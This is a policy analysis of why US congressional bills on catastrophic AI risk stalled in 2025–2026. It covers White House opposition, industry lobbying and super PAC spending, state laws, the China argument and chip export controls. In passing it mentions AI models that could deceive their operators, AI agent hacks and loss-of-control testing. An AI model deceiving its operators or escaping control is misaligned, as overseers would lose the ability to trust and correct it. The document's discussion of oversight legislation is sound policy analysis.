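Republicans in Congress did not always follow Trump on AI. In 2025 Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws, the second time despite his call for a single federal standard. But these examples are weak evidence of whether Congress would pass a safety law that Trump opposed. Members could deny him preemption by leaving it out of a bill, while a safety law would have needed their active support at every step.

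The safety bills are a better test, and they had Republican sponsors from the start. Josh Hawley went furthest, arguing on national security grounds for mandatory testing of models before deployment in a Washington Post piece on September 29, the day of the White House lunch. He would not face voters again until 2030, so he had less to fear from Trump than most of his colleagues.

Tillis had even less to lose, but he did not support Hawley's approach. Roll Call reported that he rejected Trump's "hoax" label but still wanted the industry to regulate itself first. Later that month he suggested a certification scheme, possibly similar to international quality management standards. His case suggests that some Republicans had their own doubts about the need for immediate federal rules and would have hesitated even under a president who took the danger seriously.

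Cruz had objections of his own. On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a new safety bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Its supporters were Democrats, so it was not one of the bipartisan proposals, but Cruz responded to it by stating his objections in public.

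Cruz blocked the request. He repeated his complaint about state laws and said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He also wanted a role for "independent judges". Trump had argued that a strong president was enough of a safeguard, so Cruz did not get his concern about executive power from Trump.

Most of Trump's arguments against guardrails do not apply to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, because it regulates how companies treat their staff. Yet the bill had already gone 16 months without a markup when he wrote the "hoax" posts. White House opposition probably reduced the chances of FRONTIER, S. 2938 and the Kill Switch Act, but it cannot explain why all the bills stalled.

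### Did executive action weaken the case for a law?

The administration's testing gave lawmakers a reason to wait. Hawley himself said in September that it was good that the administration was "doing some of this informally", but he wanted a law to "put a little more process around it" and make sure the testing continued. A colleague less worried about AI could agree that the informal testing was good and conclude that a law was not urgent.

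Hawley would have a strong reply to such a colleague, because an executive order lasts only as long as the president wants it to, as Trump showed by revoking Biden's testing requirements on his first day. The new framework was also much narrower than S. 2938. It selected models by their cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen or deceive its operators. It also left out open-weight models, which S. 2938 would cover. In a letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

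Executive action made a law seem more necessary to some Democrats. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to question the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. They argued that companies and the public needed clear rules instead of changing, improvised orders, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a statute. The interventions in June had shown that the government was already regulating frontier models, but without published criteria.

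Executive action was more useful to leaders who did not want to schedule a bill. At the September 29 meeting, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. They promised internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the commitment "almost like a constitution" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*), but it was only morally binding, so the government could not fine a company for breaking it.

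Two weeks earlier, the White House had been undecided about FRONTIER's auditors. By signing the commitment, Trump accepted independent audits in principle, which suggests that his main remaining objection was to making them compulsory. According to the commitment, it might "make sense to codify these steps" over time, so supporters of FRONTIER could have cited the commitment as an argument for their bill.

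Johnson used the commitment as an argument for waiting. Speaking to reporters that afternoon, he praised the industry's statement of principles instead of describing what a law should contain. But he had signaled in mid-September that the House would not act before the election, so the commitment gave him a better justification for a decision he had already made.

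## What did AI companies' lobbying and campaign money achieve?

After technology executives lobbied him, Trump called off an AI security order in May 2026 and dropped a plan for a new regulator in August. The evidence that the industry also stopped the catastrophic-risk bills is weaker than one might expect from the record sums it spent trying to influence Congress. The companies disagreed about what Congress should do, their most expensive election campaigns had poor results, and three states passed AI safety laws despite opposition from much of the industry.

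### Lobbying in Washington

Meta spent more on federal lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic and OpenAI spent far less, but Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Federal lobbying, 2026 |
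|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.9 million (third quarter) |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million (first half) |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $5 million (first half) |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million (second quarter) |
| Anthropic | Under $3.5 million | $3.5 million (first half) |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $2.2 million (first half) |

The 2026 figure for Meta comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), the one for Nvidia from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and the other 2026 figures from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI's 2025 total is an estimate based partly on the quarterly figures in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

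Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The Albanian outlet 24 Orë reported almost $6 million for the same three companies. The totals may differ because outside lobbying firms file their own reports, and adding their fees to a company's total can count the same money twice.

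These six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress, according to Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against money in politics. But most of them had many issues to work on besides catastrophic risk. For example, Google lobbied on at least a dozen AI and child-safety bills in late 2025, and Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 covered export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards.

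A disclosure form lists the issues and bills that a company lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each or which side it took. A company that lists S. 2938 could have supported the bill. Companies also spend more when they expect regulation, so high spending can be a response to a bill's good prospects as well as a cause of its failure.

### Where the election money went

AI companies and their investors also funded super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. Two rival networks did most of the spending.

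Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It raised $50.8 million in 2025, according to federal filings covered in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The group claimed $125 million for the same period, but that figure included affiliated nonprofits (NOTUS, 2026). By the election, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

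Public First, which Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation helps run, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to a related nonprofit, Public First Action (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections. The restriction may have had little practical effect, because the contribution could cover other work and free up the nonprofit's remaining funds for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PACs.

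AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). They spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. Much of the Democratic share went to a single primary in New York, where both networks spent on Democrats. The table shows some of the main races.

| Race | AI money | Result |
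|---|---|---|
| Texas 8th District, Republican primary | Leading the Future: $500,000 for Jessica Steinmann | Steinmann won |
| Illinois 2nd District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $1 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. A rival AI-funded group: about $1 million against him | Jackson lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
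| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout won the primary and lost in November |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |

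Both networks had mostly backed winners before November. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the summer, 25 had won their primaries and only Jackson had lost, according to a news story republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Every candidate Public First had supported except Bores had also won.

A high win rate is poor evidence of power, however, because a super PAC can raise it by backing candidates who would have won anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future was modeled, won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most supporting Graham.

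The New York primary is the most important of these races for the safety bills, because Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future's spending against him was more than half of what AI super PACs spent attacking candidates in the whole cycle. Pro-safety groups outspent it, with a combined $19 million according to Fortune (2026), but Bores still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law, so Leading the Future removed a candidate it disliked without gaining a vote for lighter regulation. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

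The campaign could still have scared other politicians, which is how Fairshake worked. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost, and The Argument judged that this probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose rules for cryptocurrency. Leading the Future was less successful at this. After the primary, a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to run another attack campaign like the one against Bores, according to a news story republished by Encode, an advocacy group. The attack did not deter the sponsors of FRONTIER and the AI Kill Switch Act, who introduced their bills a month after Bores lost, but there is no way to know how many other members, if any, it kept from cosponsoring.

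Voters weakened the threat further in November. Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline", and Brown won back a Senate seat despite $64 million in cryptocurrency money (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election results came too late to affect the Senate talks, which had stalled in September. They are also weak evidence that voters wanted catastrophic-risk rules, since much of the backlash was against data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

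### What the companies wanted from Congress

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He was exaggerating, given Anthropic's $20 million and the sums Public First spent on Bores. His claim is closer to the truth for the largest donors to Leading the Future, but the story on Lieu's site described the policy differences between the two networks as narrow and centered on preemption.

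The Senate draft divided OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-September, OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks between Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were skeptical, fearing that the bill would let the industry police itself. The draft would have overridden state laws, which gave OpenAI a clear commercial reason to support it, though OpenAI may also have thought the safety provisions sensible.

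Anthropic's position is harder to classify. It reportedly demanded public risk disclosures, which would have made the bill stricter. It also reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, and meeting that objection would have weakened the bill. These disagreements held up the draft. This is the best-documented case of a company delaying a federal catastrophic-risk bill, although Anthropic had paid for much of the campaign in favor of safety rules.

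The companies' positions on the introduced bills are less clear. None of the six is known to have campaigned openly against S. 2938 or FRONTIER, but they had little reason to while neither bill had a markup scheduled, and a lobbyist can object to a bill in a private meeting. Their behavior elsewhere gives some clues:

- Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied against Trump's voluntary testing order and later against an industry-run regulator, so Meta was unlikely to welcome compulsory federal testing.
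- Andreessen and Horowitz wanted preemption, which FRONTIER offered, but they would have had to accept outside audits and federal shutdown powers to get it.
- Google had interests on both sides. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded regulator, while a trade group that counts Google as a member supported Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would waive existing rules.
- Microsoft and Nvidia had little visible role in the dispute over these bills, and Nvidia had more at stake in the rules on chip exports.

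S. 2938 probably had the least industry support. It would not have preempted state AI laws, and it could have required developers to hand over their source code and model weights. A company that favored safety rules in general could reasonably object to that.

### How lobbying can stop a bill

Lobbyists can often stall a bill by persuading a committee chair that the text isn't ready, or by giving a member who already has doubts a good argument for waiting. They rarely need to change a legislator's mind about the bill itself.

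Campaign donations help donors get meetings with members of Congress and their senior aides. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. Randomly chosen offices were told that the visitors were donors, and they made a member of Congress or senior aide available three to four times as often as the other offices. The experiment measured attendance at the meetings but not whether they changed any votes.

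Hall and Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafting amendments and doing work that the legislators' own staff have no time for. This help is especially valuable on frontier AI, because few congressional aides can judge whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold or how long a serious safety test takes, and the companies have most of the relevant data. A small change in wording, such as exempting models that a company uses only internally, could remove much of a bill's effect without anyone opposing the bill in public. Safety groups also offer technical help, but they can't check a company's claims about models they haven't been able to test.

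Opponents of a bill also have an advantage, because they only need to stop it at one step, while its supporters have to get it through every step. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. Policy had not changed on about 60% of them after four years, and the side with more money did not reliably win. One reason is that wealthy interests often oppose each other, as OpenAI's backers and Anthropic did in New York. Another is that existing policy reflects earlier contests, so the richer side may be defending what it has already won.

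The industry's record in this Congress fits these findings. Eight of the largest technology and AI companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Minkin (2025), while Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws that the industry had heavily backed. The moratorium failed, as did a second attempt at preemption that December, so the industry did not get the law it most wanted. The safety bills it had reason to dislike also stalled. Industry influence could explain why those bills stalled, but the general difficulty of passing any bill could explain both that and the failure of preemption.

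Most bills fail even when nobody lobbies against them, so inaction in Congress is weak evidence that lobbying worked. Issue One relied on such evidence when it concluded that the industry's lobbying in 2025 "paid off" because Congress was sidelined on technology policy. Stronger evidence would be a sponsor who withdrew after meeting a company, or a provision removed from a draft at a company's request. Newsquawk's account of Anthropic's objections is close to that kind of evidence, but the talks stalled mainly over who would test the models.

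Spending totals can also understate influence. Federal law generally requires an employee to register as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the company over three months, so the count of 324 lobbyists does not include a chief executive who occasionally calls the President. The calls that preceded Trump's two reversals cost almost nothing and probably did more to prevent regulation than any campaign advertisement. They affected executive action directly, but they affected the bills only to the extent that Republicans in Congress were waiting for a signal from Trump.

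### Why the companies lost in three states

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic AI risk while the federal bills were stalled. The companies had lobbyists in these states too. In the first major contest, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

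Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which drew on recommendations from an expert group Newsom had convened. It required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. Wiener dropped a requirement for independent audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, the same day Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938.

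In New York, the companies gained more from the final negotiations. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained an agreement to bring the text closer to California's law. The agreement removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Leading the Future had announced its campaign against Bores about a month before Hochul signed, so the threat did not prevent the law, although it may have given the companies more leverage in the negotiations.

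In July 2026, less than a year after Wiener gave up on audits in California, Illinois enacted SB 315. It was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Industry opposition weakened the laws in California and New York but, apart from the 2024 veto, did not stop them. If lobbying had the same effect in Washington, it would probably have produced a weakened federal law. Congress passed no law at all, which suggests that lobbying was not the only cause.

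The comparison is limited, though, because Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states, and a bill there does not need 60% of the upper house to end debate. More people can stop a federal bill, so the same amount of pressure does more damage. Suppose a bill normally has an 80% chance of getting through each step, and lobbying reduces this to 70%. If a state bill has three steps, its overall chance would fall by a third, from 51% to 34%. If a federal bill has six, its overall chance would fall by more than half, from 26% to 12%. The steps aren't independent in practice, but the example shows how companies could lose in Albany and still make a large difference in Washington.

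The companies may also have fought harder against some federal proposals than against the state laws. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. S. 2938 would have been much more intrusive. A company could also tolerate a state law while hoping that Congress would later override it, but no higher level of government could override a federal law.

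FRONTIER is the closest federal equivalent of the state laws, which its sponsors used as models. By July 2026, California already required the largest developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and Illinois was about to require them to hire auditors. FRONTIER would have added licensed verifiers and emergency orders, but it would also have replaced state duties with one set of federal rules. The industry therefore had less reason to fight FRONTIER than S. 2938, but neither bill got a markup.

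## Did fear of falling behind China stop the bills?

In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump both gave competition with China as a reason to leave AI developers alone. Safety requirements take up staff time and can delay releases. Chinese companies training models in China would not face these requirements, so they could catch up while American companies waited for auditors and officials. If China took the lead, its military could get the most capable hacking tools first, and American safety rules would not apply to the most dangerous models. A rule could then make each American model a little safer but leave Americans in more danger overall.

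### A moratorium that nobody had introduced

Johnson made the argument on CNN on September 13, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Jake Tapper asked him about regulation (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*), but Johnson talked mostly about a halt to AI development. He said Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" because "China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported.

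Trump made a broader argument. According to the text linked by Solender, he wrote in one of his "hoax" posts that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". In the same post, he complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

The four introduced bills mostly required testing, reports and audits, and none would have imposed a moratorium. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, could have delayed a release if federal testers were slow. The emergency powers in FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act could have halted particular models, but not AI development as a whole.

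Johnson was therefore answering Amodei, not the sponsors of these bills. His objection fits the stricter SAFE AI Act better, but its sponsors did not publish even an outline until two months after he spoke. Johnson left some room for legislation, saying of any action by Congress that "it's got to be done right" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

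### How much of the lead was at stake?

The United States was ahead of China in AI, but not by much. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Both figures leave out unreleased models, so the gap between the best models in each country could be larger or smaller.

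With a three-month lead, even a brief delay matters. Suppose that federal testing under S. 2938 held up every American release by 30 days, the longest period of early government access in Trump's voluntary framework. The public lead would shrink from three months to two, a substantial loss. It would then stay at about two months, because each later release would also be 30 days late and developers could keep working on the next model in the meantime.

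AI companies could lose more time if officials had to test models before the companies used them internally, as the SAFE draft would require. Companies use their newest models to write code and do research, so delaying one model could slow work on the next. The China argument is much stronger against such a rule than against FRONTIER, which would not normally make companies wait.

FRONTIER would mainly cost companies money. Its framework and audit duties would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. If compliance cost a company at that minimum $10 million a year, which is only a guess, that would be 3% of its AI spending. The share would be far smaller for Google or OpenAI, and California already required some of the same work.

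The premise that Chinese developers face no comparable duties is partly true. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Providers must also ensure that their models' output complies with state censorship rules. Chinese companies therefore have to satisfy officials before they launch a chatbot, which is more than FRONTIER would require of American companies.

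But those measures mostly govern what a model says to the public. They exempt research and internal use and do not require anything like S. 2938's tests for loss of control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is only guidance. Trump was wrong if he meant that China leaves AI unregulated, though he had a point that China does not impose the specific duties in these bills. The day after his post, Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) described China as worried about AI too.

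The American bills would have covered some Chinese systems too. S. 2938 covers any system above its computing threshold that a company deploys in American commerce, with no exception for foreign developers. But it would be difficult to enforce against a Chinese company with no American office, especially if customers could download the model.

### Testing as a defense against China

Some of the strongest supporters of safety rules were also wary of China. In January 2025, Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off AI research and trade between the US and China. Eight months later he introduced S. 2938 and defended mandatory testing on national security grounds. In their letter to congressional leaders, he and Richard Blumenthal wrote that recent hacks by AI agents had removed any doubt that these systems could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure", Solender reported.

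Safety rules could also help protect the American lead over China. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, China would have that model at once, whereas a 30-day testing delay could only narrow the lead slightly. FRONTIER would have made developers report such a theft, and S. 2938's testers would have looked for ways that a foreign adversary could turn a system into a weapon. But reporting a theft would not recover the weights, and S. 2938 carried its own risk of theft from the Energy Department.

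Other Republicans also thought the US could adopt AI guardrails and still beat China. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, wanted guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*.

### Chip controls in the defense bills

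The positions members of Congress took on chip export controls are one test of how much fear of China influenced them. Advanced AI depends on chips designed by American companies, above all Nvidia. Restricting sales of these chips to China would slow Chinese developers without putting any safety duties on American ones. So members who opposed the safety bills mainly out of fear of Chinese AI would have good reason to support the controls.

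The GAIN AI Act, by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, included it in a package of amendments to the annual defense bill. In September 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to remove it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted to flood world markets with American chips and worried that the measure would conflict with its recent chip deals with China.

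The measure passed the Senate anyway, but the House version of the defense bill had no equivalent (Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, 2025). The House had passed its version 231 to 196 without GAIN or two other proposed chip controls, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials asked members of Congress in November to reject GAIN. The negotiators left it out in December.

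Both sides of the fight over the GAIN AI Act claimed to be protecting American competitiveness. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the bill would restrict even older chips that posed no threat to national security. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, which would have kept them ahead of Chinese rivals in access to chips, according to TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

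Chip controls did better in 2026. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill to track advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In July Banks got a new measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's defense bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, counted three such measures on their way into the defense bill.

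By September Wicker had agreed to include a chip-tracking bill by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. Industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep it out. They argued that it would reinforce a perception that American products "cannot be trusted". Roll Call reported that Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition. The Dutch government objected to another of the measures on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

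Then a scandal weakened the main opponent of export controls. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion" (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). The same day, Johnson said he favored limits on chip exports and saw "a developing consensus" for them (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

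Huang had returned to the job by December 3, when he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also reported that Trump had publicly supported him. The committee's chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, backed the chip measures for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add three of the measures to the defense bill.

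| Measure | What it would do | Position, December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers first claim on advanced chips | Dropped from the 2025 defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defense bill |
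| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching rules | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defense bill |

Congress had not passed the defense bill by December 5, so the chip controls were not yet law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also supports AI safety rules, gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it because he wanted its military spending.

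### Why chip controls got further

The Nvidia scandal helped, but it came months after the unanimous committee vote and the agreement to put chip measures in the Senate's defense bill. The scandal may have mattered most for Scott and Johnson, who gave their support afterwards.

Chip controls had the support of the right committees. Wicker was willing to put them in a defense bill he managed, where a rule about what the Chinese military can buy belongs. S. 2938, by contrast, needed a markup from Ted Cruz, who was himself trying to loosen rules on AI. Chip controls also extended a licensing system that the Commerce Department already ran, while most of the safety bills needed new testers, auditors or regulators.

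Members could also support chip controls without agreeing about the dangers of AI. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wants strict AI regulation. But she said at the December hearing that "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", she had not met an American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States, except for Huang and his friends in the administration (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

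Nvidia and the White House defeated GAIN in 2025 but could not keep its successors out of the 2026 negotiations. Opposition from a rich company and a president can therefore delay a popular AI bill without deciding whether it eventually passes. Supporters of the chip bills also had an extra year to try again after their first defeat, unlike supporters of FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act.

### A cause or a justification?

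For Trump, China looks more like a justification. His administration fought GAIN and allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, including the H200 under licenses granted in May 2026. A president who mainly feared a Chinese lead in AI would probably have done the opposite. In November, Scissors and Wong (2026) similarly argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

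The administration argued, coherently, that if the world builds its AI on American chips, American companies earn more and other countries depend on them. The White House also told Roll Call that its export controls were the most rigorous in modern history, and it had tried to stop the smuggling of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Trump may sincerely have wanted to beat China, but that does not explain well why his positions on chip sales and on safety rules both spared American companies a restriction.

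Johnson's motives are harder to judge. His support for chip limits in November is consistent with a real concern about China, though he voiced it after the scandal had made such limits popular. But his belief that AI companies could police themselves would have led him to oppose the safety bills even if China had no AI industry.

In the Senate, China does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Talks on a bipartisan draft stalled mostly over who would test the models, and Cruz objected to Mark Warner's bill over state laws and official power. Some Republicans may have worried about China in private, and the risk of falling behind gave others an easy public reason to wait, but there is little sign that any of the bills lost a vote because of it.

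Fear of China could also have been an argument for the bills. Scott opened the December hearing by saying that losing the AI race was "not an option", according to Hendrix's transcript. He then asked whether American companies could be "entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight". Scott was asking about chips, but Hawley had been asking a similar question about AI models for more than a year.

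## Did child safety take the place of catastrophic risk?

Ted Cruz cancelled the AI markup he had planned before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, as Stan reported. On August 5 his committee approved four bills on children's online safety and took up nothing on catastrophic risk. The focus on child safety seems to explain only part of the inaction on catastrophic risk, because nearly all the children's bills stalled too, and Cruz still held no markup on catastrophic risk after his committee had dealt with them.

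### The children's bills

One of these measures, the Take It Down Act by Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, became law. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

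Josh Hawley led two bills on harm from chatbots. He introduced the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, in the same week as his catastrophic-risk bill, S. 2938, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people they harm could sue under federal product liability law. A month later Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) for minors and make companies verify users' ages. Both bills went to the Judiciary Committee, and neither had become law by early December 2026.

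The 2026 package on children's online safety came in two competing versions. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into the KIDS Act. It approved the bill in March by 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, then agreed on a compromise with Frank Pallone that let states pass stricter laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29 under suspension of the rules. The bill received 11 more votes than the 256 it needed under that procedure.

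The Senate version centers on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), by Marsha Blackburn and Blumenthal. KOSA would impose a duty of care on platforms to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression, while the KIDS Act would require only "reasonable policies" against a different list of harms. The Senate passed an earlier KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. Blumenthal called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026), and Blackburn called it "toothless".

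The table shows how far the Take It Down Act and the 2026 bills got. The August results come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

| Measure | Lead sponsors | Main provision | Votes | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Removal of intimate images published without consent | Senate: unanimous consent. House: 409–2 | Law since May 2025 |
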